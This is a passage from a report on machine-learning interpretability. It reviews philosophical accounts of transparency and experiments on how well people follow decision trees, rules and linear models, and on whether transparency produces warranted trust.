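Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency by the level of a system that a person understands. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

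An applicant's refusal could result from a problem at any of these levels. The lender's decision tree might have a badly chosen threshold, the code might treat a missing income as zero, or someone might have typed her debt ratio as 53% instead of 35%. Reading the tree would reveal only the badly chosen threshold, however small and intuitive the tree was.

Creel argues that a system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others, and gives examples from science. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the data of telescopes carried by balloons, which reading the algorithm would not reveal. Climate models accumulate local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, which can make the overall algorithm obscure even to the people who wrote it.

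Creel believes that structural transparency captures the best features of both simulatability and decomposability. This is plausible for a large program, where people lack a map of how the parts work together. Structural transparency is less helpful for parity or the tree containing V7, since a map of either would be easy to draw but would leave the reader just as puzzled. Creel's division shows what someone has to understand, and simplicity and intuitiveness help explain why they might succeed or fail at each level.

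### Krishnan's doubt

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether we need a concept of interpretability. According to the summary of her argument in Beisbart and Räz's *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), people want interpretability because it helps them justify a model's results, find discrimination, and combine a model with human judgement. Each of these goals can be described without mentioning interpretability, so Krishnan concludes that researchers should pursue them directly. On this view, a regulator worried about discrimination should test the lender's decisions for discrimination, and needn't ask whether the model is transparent.

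Beisbart and Räz think this is too hasty, and give two replies. The first is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is one of the aims of science. But they concede earlier in the paper that this is hard to establish, since scientists want to understand phenomena they find worth studying, and a model may not be one of those. Their second and better reply is that interpretability may be a useful means to many ends, like money. We can describe everything money buys without mentioning money, but it is still worth having when we don't know what we'll need.

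The comparison with money fits cases where nobody knows in advance what to test for. A regulator with a list of tests might never check whether missing a payment can help an applicant, because the idea is absurd. Anyone who read the parity rule would immediately see that it can. This advantage requires a model small enough to read and a reader who knows what the inputs mean, so it doesn't extend to everything people call interpretable.

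Krishnan's doubt is strongest against the general word "interpretability". "Simple" and "intuitive" are easier to defend because each can be tied to something a person can check. Beisbart and Räz similarly note that people may disagree about which aspects of interpretability matter most, but whether a model satisfies a particular aspect is a matter of fact.

### The appeal of simplicity in medicine

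Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, agrees with Krishnan that opacity matters only when it gets in the way of some purpose. The two purposes Grote names in medicine are helping developers judge whether a model will still work in another hospital and helping doctors decide when to overrule it. Grote finds simple models intuitively appealing, and notes that philosophers and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories if all else is equal, because they consider it more elegant or closer to the truth. But beyond toy examples, this appeal needs supporting evidence, and even a decision tree can have so many nodes that doctors lose sight of how it works as a whole.

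Grote distinguishes two ways to design an interpretable medical model. The strong version uses only simple models such as decision trees and regression. The moderate version keeps a neural network but builds in components that doctors can understand. Grote doubts that the strong version is feasible where a neural network performs extremely well, as in many imaging tasks, and considers the moderate version more promising. In this report's terms, the moderate version gives up simplicity but is meant to keep some intuitiveness.

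The main example is a 2021 model by Barnett and colleagues that examines mammograms for signs of cancer. Radiologists had marked the edges of suspicious masses on some of the training images, and the developers penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of an image. The trained model compares regions of a new mammogram with typical examples learned from earlier cases, and shows the doctor which regions it used. Radiologists also reason by comparing cases, so they can judge whether the model's comparisons make sense.

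On a standard measure of how well malignant masses are distinguished from benign ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.91 and the model about 0.84. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, so nobody knows how much the intuitive component reduced accuracy. Nor has anyone shown that this component reduces doctors' errors. The approach may also be hard to extend to diseases that medicine understands poorly, because developers have less expert knowledge to build in.

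The network that finds the regions is still large, and a radiologist can't interpret its individual weights. Only the last stage, the comparison with known cases, is intuitive. Grote admits that this blurs the distinction between a model that is interpretable by design and one explained afterwards, and asks whether it matters if the comparison component is inside the network's last layers or on top of them. If the diagnosis has to pass through the comparison, the doctor sees a real step in the calculation. But a doctor who finds the comparison convincing still doesn't know why the network treated the two images as similar.

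## Experiments on how well people can follow a model

A doctor who finds a model's comparisons convincing may still be unable to predict what the model will do. Experimenters can test whether people can make such predictions by giving them a model, asking questions with right answers, and recording their accuracy and how long they take. Most of these experiments vary the model's size or form, and few vary how meaningful its parts are to the reader, so there is better evidence about simplicity than about intuitiveness.

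### The tasks

The loan tree can illustrate the usual tasks. In a simulation task, people run the model on a case, for example an applicant with a debt ratio of 35% and one late payment. In a verification task, they check whether a suggested answer agrees with the model. In a "what if" task, they say what would happen if the same applicant had three late payments. Some experiments also ask about the model as a whole, such as whether the tree refuses everyone with an income below $60,000. (It doesn't, since low earners with little debt and few late payments get their loans.)

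Simulation is the most direct test of Lipton's simulatability. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues used the more demanding test described earlier, in which people classify new cases after the program is put away. A clerk who can run the tree with V7 in it would pass a simulation test by following instructions, but would have to remember what the tree does to pass Muggleton's test. Most of the experiments described here keep the model in view, so they test whether people can use it rather than whether they have learned anything from it.

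### Path length and total size

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested how the shape of a decision tree affects how well people can use it. They recruited 69 researchers, teaching staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, so everyone knew the subject. Participants classified animals, worked out which features would have to change for an animal to move to another class, checked general statements against the tree, and looked for exceptions within a class, such as birds that can't fly.

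The researchers changed one property at a time. The strongest influence was how far down the tree a person has to read to find the answer, which they call question depth. In the classification task, greater depth made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree also slowed people down, but less consistently, and not when the question was trivial. The two effects were closer in size when people had to check statements or find exceptions, because these tasks involve more of the tree. Depth had no statistically significant effect on how often people were right, but 97.6% of answers in the classification task were correct, which left little room for an effect there.

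These results fit Lipton's suggestion that total size and the work needed for one prediction are different kinds of simulatability. They also show that people's opinions of a tree can differ from their performance with it. When people rated how easy whole trees were to understand, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. Such ratings therefore mostly reflect total size and are a poor guide to how quickly people can classify a case.

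The wording of a question mattered more than any property of the tree. People took longer and made more mistakes when the statement they had to check contained a negation. Expertise mattered only for some tasks. Data mining specialists found 89% of the exceptions and students found 64%, but the two groups checked statements equally well. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to much larger trees, whose transparency people are most likely to dispute.

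### Tables, trees and rules

The same decisions can also be easier or harder to follow depending on their format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision trees and lists of rules with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid. In the version that did best, every case matches exactly one entry. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

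*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, reports that students were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models led to slower and less accurate answers. Students found questions about a model's logic considerably harder than classifying a new case, so a person who passes a simulation test may still struggle to check a general claim about the model. Huysmans and colleagues also tested whether performance depends on how well the format matches the task, and found only limited support.

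*Structured tools and conditional logic* reports a laboratory experiment on the kind of work programmers do. In one task, people had to identify the conditions that lead to each action. They did better with decision trees than with structured English (plain instructions laid out like a program), and better with structured English than with tables. The studies differ in their tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to call any format the most transparent. A tree, a table and a list of rules can all have the same inputs and produce the same outputs, so knowing what the inputs mean wouldn't tell us which one people will follow best.

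### Trees, linear models and neural networks

While Huysmans and colleagues compared formats that all rely on explicit conditions, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues compared models that calculate in different ways in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They paid 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units in its hidden layer, and analysed the answers of the 930 who got a basic addition question right and said they had tried their best.

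The models used two, four or eight inputs, labelled with letters, and classified artificial data with at least 99% accuracy. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results, with a separate page for each layer of the network. After running a model on one case, they had to give its output for a slightly different case. The answer was always yes or no, and the researchers chose the cases so that guessing would be right half the time.

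| Model | Ran the model correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People given trees did best on every measure. On the "what if" question, people given logistic regression did better than people given the network, who did no better than chance. In simulation, the difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant.

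The percentages overstate how many people could run each of the three models, because they include lucky guesses. If everyone who failed to run a model guessed instead, about 54% of people ran the tree successfully, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. These estimates are rough, since someone who makes an arithmetic mistake isn't guessing, but they suggest that most people couldn't reliably run even a small linear model by hand.

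The result for logistic regression fits poorly with Räz's account, in which linear models are easy to grasp because a change in an input has the same effect everywhere. A participant who had already worked out the total could have answered the "what if" question by multiplying one weight by the change in one input. The worksheet showed the earlier calculation, yet only 62% got the answer right. In Räz's defence, Friedler and colleagues deliberately avoided displays that might give people insight into how a model behaves, and they say that their results concern the models and the worksheets together. The experiment is good evidence that laypeople don't discover this shortcut for themselves, but weaker evidence about how a credit analyst who has learned to read weights would do.

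Friedler and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a computer executes to make a prediction could replace experiments on people. As the number rose, people took longer with all three kinds of model. In their example, a tree takes 17 operations to reach a leaf at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10. Each extra question adds three operations, which are looking up an input, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. For trees, the operation count is therefore question depth in another unit, and the finding agrees with Piltaver's.

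The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For decision trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations increased, but there was no clear trend for logistic regression or the neural network. The operation counts for those two models covered smaller ranges. The network also always took more operations than logistic regression, so nobody can tell from these data whether people did worse on the network because it had more steps or because its steps were harder to follow.

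### Which operations are hard

Counting operations treats adding two numbers and taking a cosine as equally difficult. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used people's answers to estimate separately how much each adds to a formula's difficulty. They generated 1,000 mathematical formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey, which received 334 responses from university departments and social media. Each person answered four questions about a formula's output or graph and four about how it behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within bounds.

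The researchers grouped formulas with similar features and multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to the 73 groups that had enough answers:

$$\text{score}=79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_{\text{o}}-3.4\,n_{\text{nao}}-4.5\,n_{\text{naoc}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the total number of symbols (variables, constants and operations), $n_{\text{o}}$ is the number of operations, $n_{\text{nao}}$ is the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic, and $n_{\text{naoc}}$ is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. A plus sign lowers the score by 0.7 points, since it counts both as a symbol and as an operation. A sine lowers it by 4.1. A sum of seven variables scores higher (73.5) than sin(cos *x*) (66.2), although the sum has 13 symbols and sin(cos *x*) has only three.

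The formula explains about half of the variation between groups that it hadn't been fitted to, with a mean error of 26%, so a gap of seven points between two formulas means little. The broader finding, that the kind of operation mattered more than the number of symbols, is more useful. Because the formula's weights come from readers' answers, it also weakens the objection that counting depends on an arbitrary choice of basic operations. The weights would probably be different for engineers, who use sines every day, but Virgolin and colleagues had too few respondents to estimate weights for different levels of expertise.

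They describe the questions about a formula's behaviour as a test of Lipton's decomposability. In this report's terms, these questions test whether a calculation is graspable. The variables had names like $x_1$, so the survey couldn't show whether people do better when they know what the inputs mean.

### The cost of new concepts

Developers sometimes shorten a model by naming a combination of conditions. A lender might define "stretched" as having more than two late payments or a debt ratio above 40%, and then write rules about stretched applicants. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a combination that people can handle as one item. Chunks ought to help, because people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

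Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested this with decision sets, which are collections of independent rules. Unlike the entries in a rule list, these rules can be read in any order, and an earlier experiment had found that people described the decisions of such sets faster and more accurately than those of rule lists. Lage and colleagues wrote their own decision sets about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Separate groups of participants saw sets that varied in one of three ways:

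- size, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in the output of each rule
- intermediate concepts, with 1, 3 or 5 of them, either defined by name on a separate line or written out inside the rules
- repetition, with the features of the case in question appearing between 2 and 5 times

Everyone did simulation, verification and "what if" tasks. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time taken to give a correct answer.

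| Change to the decision set | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

An additional concept added about as much time as five or six additional lines. Both effects of concepts were statistically significant in both versions, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The paper is inconsistent about size, because its text reports significant effects only in the food version, but its table of results gives much stronger evidence in the medical version. Developers of decision sets had been penalising overlap between rules, which is close to what Lage and colleagues mean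 by repetition, but penalising repetition was apparently less useful than penalising size or concepts.

The researchers had not expected people to be faster when the concepts were written out. Counting lines predicts the right direction, since each named concept needs a line for its definition. But with an average of three concepts, it predicts a difference of about three seconds, not the eight to thirteen observed. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Counting conditions can even predict the wrong direction. If three rules use the concept "stretched", writing it out takes six conditions, while naming it takes five, two for the definition and three for the uses of the name.

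This is a reason not to treat a short model as transparent when its shortness comes from new vocabulary. It also bears indirectly on the choice between counting and intuitiveness. A loan officer doesn't have to look up "debt ratio", but an applicant might, and both would have to look up V7. The same term could slow one reader by several seconds and another not at all, and a count that ignores the reader wouldn't reflect the difference. The experiment couldn't show this, because every named concept was new to every participant. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether the delay shrinks as concepts become more familiar or appear more often.

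None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so a harder model mostly made them slower. The task did affect accuracy. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for simulation in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the food version. These questions asked whether changing a feature would affect the correctness of a recommendation, so people had to consider the case both before and after the change, as a refused applicant must when she wonders what to change.

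The ranking of concepts above size and repetition warrants some caution. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions. Those who remained were probably better at logic than most people. They also tested the three kinds of complexity on different people with different decision sets. Lage and colleagues defend their recruitment by saying that they make no direct comparisons between experiments, yet their main conclusion ranks results from separate experiments. Still, the gap between six seconds and one is large enough that a better test may well give the same ranking.

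Other experiments on model size have had mixed results. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found longer models of house prices harder to simulate, but they also cite several studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. Lage and colleagues suspect that differences in tasks, models or definitions of interpretability could explain the conflict.

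### Familiar names

Testing whether familiar concepts help, independently of model size, requires keeping a model's structure fixed and changing only what its parts mean to the reader. Friedler and Virgolin removed meaning from the inputs, and Lage removed prior knowledge. Piltaver and colleagues kept the subject familiar. They did show people the same tree with meaningful and meaningless names, but asked only which version was more comprehensible. Ratings favored the meaningful version by an average of 1.54 points on a scale from −3 to 3. These ratings may not reflect how well people could follow the trees, because the same participants' opinions about the effect of depth did not match their performance.

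The effect of anonymous symbols in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* is better evidence, because the experimenters measured performance. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster, the opposite of what happened with the aliens' concepts. Familiar names therefore probably make a model of a given size easier to follow. But this evidence comes from small logic programs, and the benefit may not be as large for a credit model with 40 inputs.

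### When reading a model makes people worse

Muggleton and colleagues also compared people who saw a machine-learned program with people who saw only examples. Participants could not work out one relational concept (a concept about how things are connected) from examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. The computer scientist Donald Michie had proposed this kind of teaching, in which a program improves people's own performance, as the highest standard for machine learning.

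The later *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) found that such teaching can make people perform worse. People learned to play a simple two-player game, some on their own and some with help from rules that a program had learned. Some rules made people better players than those who had learned unaided, while others made them significantly worse.

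Ai and colleagues explain the difference with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two limits on a useful explanation. The rules must not be too complex to learn, and applying them must take less mental work than solving the problem by a basic method. A developer could estimate the complexity of the rules by counting, but the comparison with a basic method also depends on what the person can already do. Even a short set of rules could take too much mental work if each rule required a player to think several moves ahead. The harm in this experiment was to people's own skill at the game, so they might still have applied the rules correctly with the rules in front of them.

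## Transparency and trust

People who can follow a model may still rely on it too much or too little, although advocates of transparency often expect it to prevent both. In *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) think doctors will probably need to understand and trust a model's outputs before explaining them to patients. Whether understanding leads to trust depends on what "trust" means and on how people behave when they use a model they can follow.

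### What "trust" can mean

Lipton distinguishes several things that people might mean by trusting a model. One is confidence that it will perform well. By that definition, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust, and nobody needs to understand it. Another is comfort, since a person may feel more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding has no practical use. A third is willingness to hand over control to the model, which depends on which cases it gets right as well as how many.

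Suppose a loan officer gets 15 out of 100 applications wrong, and two models are each 90% accurate on the same applications. The first model's 10 mistakes are all among the officer's 15, so the lender loses nothing by letting it decide alone. The second model's 10 mistakes are all on applications that the officer got right. It is still more accurate than the officer overall, but the lender might do better by keeping the officer to catch some of those mistakes.

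A model can also be accurate at the wrong task. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Someone might trust its forecasts but not trust it to account for racial bias in the records, or for the effect of its forecasts on where police make arrests.

People can trust a model in any of these senses without good reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, and proposes a causal test. If making the model worse at predicting, while changing nothing else, would lower the user's trust, then the trust is warranted. Trust based on an attractive screen design would stay the same, so it is unwarranted. Even trust in a good model is unwarranted if the user would have trusted a bad model just as much.

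In this report, warranted trust means relying on a model because of evidence about how it behaves. This fits the causal test, because the evidence would change if the model behaved differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when someone relies on a good model without clear evidence for doing so. It also notes that a user's ability to evaluate a model doesn't make the model more accurate. At best, that ability improves how the user relies on the model.

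### The argument from transparency to trust

The argument that transparency produces warranted trust has three premises:

1. People understand a transparent model.
2. People who understand a model notice when it is wrong.
3. People who notice when a model is wrong rely on it only where it is right.

The loan tree, for example, does not check income if the debt ratio is low, so it would approve someone who earns $3,000 a year and has no debts or late payments. An officer who understands the tree should notice this, overrule the tree for such applicants, and follow it for the rest.

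The first premise is close to the definition of transparency, although many people struggle to follow even small models. The other two are claims about how people behave. An officer might understand exactly how the tree works but never ask whether it suits a particular applicant, or might notice a mistake and still defer to the tree.

### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the argument in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

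The researchers varied how they presented the model. Some participants had a model with two inputs and others had one with all eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. In dollars, the two-input model was

price = 350,000 × (bathrooms) + 1,000 × (square feet) − 260,000

The eight-input model kept these numbers and added six more weights. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' prices were the same for all but one apartment, so differences in how people behaved had to come from the presentation.

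In the first two experiments, people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had odd layouts. One, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model predicts a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, so anyone who understood the formula had a reason to give a lower estimate than the model's.

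The table shows how far apart the groups were, in standard errors. (A standard error measures how much a difference is likely to vary by chance, and a difference of more than about two is usually statistically significant.)

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's output: two visible weights against all other groups | 12.1 (better) | 10.4 (better) | Not tested | Not tested |
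| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Not tested |
| Marking down the three-bathroom apartment: visible weights against hidden ones | 3.0 (worse) | 4.2 (worse) | 0.2 | 3.7 (worse) without a warning, 0.0 with one |

People who saw two weights were much better at guessing the model's output, which supports the premise that people understand a transparent model if it is small enough. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

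The third experiment measured reliance in another way. People estimated every price before they knew there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction and scores 0.5. Scores did not differ significantly between people who saw two weights and people who saw only the eight-input model's output. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

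People's stated trust in the model didn't match their behavior. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were more confident in the model's predictions than people who saw only the eight-input model's output, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the model more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

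Showing all eight weights seems to have made things worse. In the first two experiments, people who saw them were worse at guessing the model's output than the other groups taken together, by more than seven standard errors. Their own estimates were also further from the model's predictions and less accurate. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. Anyone who has rented an apartment would recognise all eight inputs, so meaningful inputs were not enough to prevent this. However, the model subtracted money for each additional room to correct for what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have taken this for a mistake.

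### Why showing the weights hid the mistake

Most surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who saw the weights, including the one for bathrooms, stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't. (The results for the other odd apartment, which had two bathrooms, were less clear.) In the third experiment this difference disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, because people busy with a display full of numbers may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess about the model's output was still on the screen. Those who had seen two weights guessed the output accurately, so their anchor was too high. Those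 who hadn't seen the weights wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guess was lower than the model's output and gave them a better anchor. In the third experiment, everyone's anchor was their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. It used only the two-input model, and half the participants saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, so anchoring on a guess can't fully explain this. With the message, people corrected the model more, and showing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The results were similar for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

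These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. Two weights and a constant are not much to take in. People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see how it was calculated, and the warning would have helped in that case too.

Understanding the model did not help participants notice its mistakes as they priced one apartment after another. It did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartments after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. They had time to study the formula and were looking for a flaw, while most users, like the participants, have a different job to do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimates first, and hiding the weights until they ask to see them.

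The experiments tested laypeople using one kind of model in one housing market, and the researchers acknowledge that doctors, judges or data scientists might behave differently. But it is no longer safe to assume that showing people how a model works will help them catch its errors.

### Which rules people accept

Other researchers have asked people which models they find convincing, without testing how well people use them. In five experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 390 people pairs of rules that programs had learned and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible, collecting 2,958 judgements. The two rules usually covered about the same number of cases, but one was longer. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores, while the other used only its smell.

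The experiment on length used 1,002 of the judgements. The table gives the rank correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility. The correlation is 1 if people's preference for the longer rule always grows with the gap in length, and −1 if their preference for the shorter rule always does.

| Subject of the rules | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
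| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |

People didn't prefer shorter rules on any subject, and they significantly preferred longer ones for mushrooms and cities, possibly because longer rules can give a fuller picture. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants, but a description that also mentions tusks, big ears and thick grey skin sounds more like an explanation.

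People also prefer longer rules because they misread "and". Inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups, but a rule with two conditions applies only to cases that meet both. When Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions that screened out people who made this mistake, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Between 31% and 44% of people failed the new questions, compared with 11% to 13% before, so many readers may not know which cases a list of conditions covers.

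Another experiment also showed people how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. They tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions, but the number of films had no significant effect on their preference. One rule, for example, was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and another for 29 of 55 (53%). This difference of one percentage point could easily be chance, because the second figure has a standard error of almost seven points.

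Experts have shown some of the same preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred a method that listed every attribute of the patient with a weight for or against the diagnosis.

Prior knowledge may determine whether people find larger models easier to understand. In a 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students compared decision trees and rule sets. The students rated larger models as more understandable when the data concerned labour, a subject they were expected to know about, and smaller models as more understandable when the data concerned contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson think the extra steps in larger models helped people who knew the subject and confused people who didn't. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other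 ways, so the experiment can't show that knowledge was the cause.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), the online version of a 2001 paper by Pazzani and colleagues, tested whether experts are more willing to use rules that agree with medical knowledge. A program learned rules from two sets of medical data, one on dementia screening, with and without monotonicity constraints, which stopped it from treating a known warning sign as reassuring. Experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. The study doesn't show whether they would have accepted a correct rule that contradicted their expectations.

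### Plausible and wrong

These preferences are a problem because a plausible model can still be wrong. Suppose errors in the lender's records cause the training program to set the loan tree's first threshold at 30% instead of 40%. The new tree makes worse decisions, but it uses the same three factors, and 30% sounds as reasonable as 40%. An officer who trusted the original tree because its criteria made sense would trust the new one just as much. By the causal test, the officer's trust in the original tree was therefore unwarranted, even though that tree was good.

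Developers who want acceptance can increase misplaced trust in a model without changing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that medical experts found rules more plausible when supporting factors accompanied them. These factors are facts that are more common in one group of patients than another but aren't part of the rule. They may be true and useful, but a doctor who believes the rule uses them will trust it in cases where it ignores them.

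Recent research still relies heavily on opinions. In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates post-hoc explanations from the viewpoint of, for example, a manager or an end user. It scores perceived simplicity, transparency and trust calibration separately from 1 to 7, where trust calibration is how well a person's trust matches the explained model's trustworthiness. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of human judges. But even perfect agreement would show only that people *think* an explanation will calibrate their trust. In the apartment experiments, people's stated confidence poorly predicted how they used the model.

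Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who build and use systems in which several language models work together. One participant thought that developers need details to find bugs, while end users benefit from summaries that build trust. Others wanted products to include plain statements of what they can't do. The interviews didn't measure reliance, but the apartment experiments give some reason to prefer stating limits. A summary could build trust even in a system that doesn't deserve it, whereas a statement of limits, like the message in red, shows users where to be careful.

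### Trust based on a record of reliability

People may be able to have warranted trust in a model without reading it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. They interpret Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity to mean that a person can't access and survey every step in the justification of a process's result. If people had to survey every step, they could hardly ever be justified in believing a simulation. Julian Newman objects that well-designed software isn't opaque, because its modular structure lets people find errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good software design also hides details from programmers on purpose.

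Their solution, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, and that they can establish reliability from outside. They give four sources of evidence for it:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does the intended calculation and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
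- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek think much of this extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. For a lender using a neural network, the main evidence would be how often past borrowers repaid when the network predicted they would.

Trust based on such a record does well on the causal test. If the network got worse at predicting repayment, its record would get worse too, and people who relied on that record would trust it less. Someone who trusts a model because it sounds sensible could go on trusting it after its predictions got worse.

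A model's track record can leave out some of its mistakes. A lender that uses a neural network to decide on loans finds out whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. The network could wrongly refuse thousands of good borrowers without any effect on its record. A record of accurate crime forecasts is similarly incomplete if the police records are biased, because the forecasts and the data used to check them share that bias.

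Simulations also often have known laws built into them, which many learned models lack. Physicists who simulate galaxies this way have some reason to expect the simulation to work in conditions nobody has observed. Durán and Formanek consider such grounding at best necessary for reliability, not sufficient. A network trained only on loan records has no comparable laws built in, so the justification for trusting it depends more on its past performance, which is weaker evidence of how it will work in new conditions such as a recession.

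Random testing can also miss rare cases. If one apartment in 1,000 has far more bathrooms than bedrooms, a random test on 500 apartments has a 61% chance of including none of them. The model could score well and still overprice the next such apartment by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Careful testers would include odd apartments on purpose, as a defender of reliabilism can answer, but they would have to think of them first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought of theirs by reading the model's weights.

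## Neural networks, where connections are counted and features named

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could find a flaw by reading their formula because it had only two weights and a constant. A large language model has billions of weights, and reading one per second nonstop would take almost 32 years per billion, so the model is far from simple. It isn't intuitive either, because many of its neurons (the units that pass numbers from one layer to the next) don't match any concept a reader has.

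Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Some train networks with very few connections, so that there are fewer to trace. Others search the activity of ordinary networks for features they can name.

### Superposition

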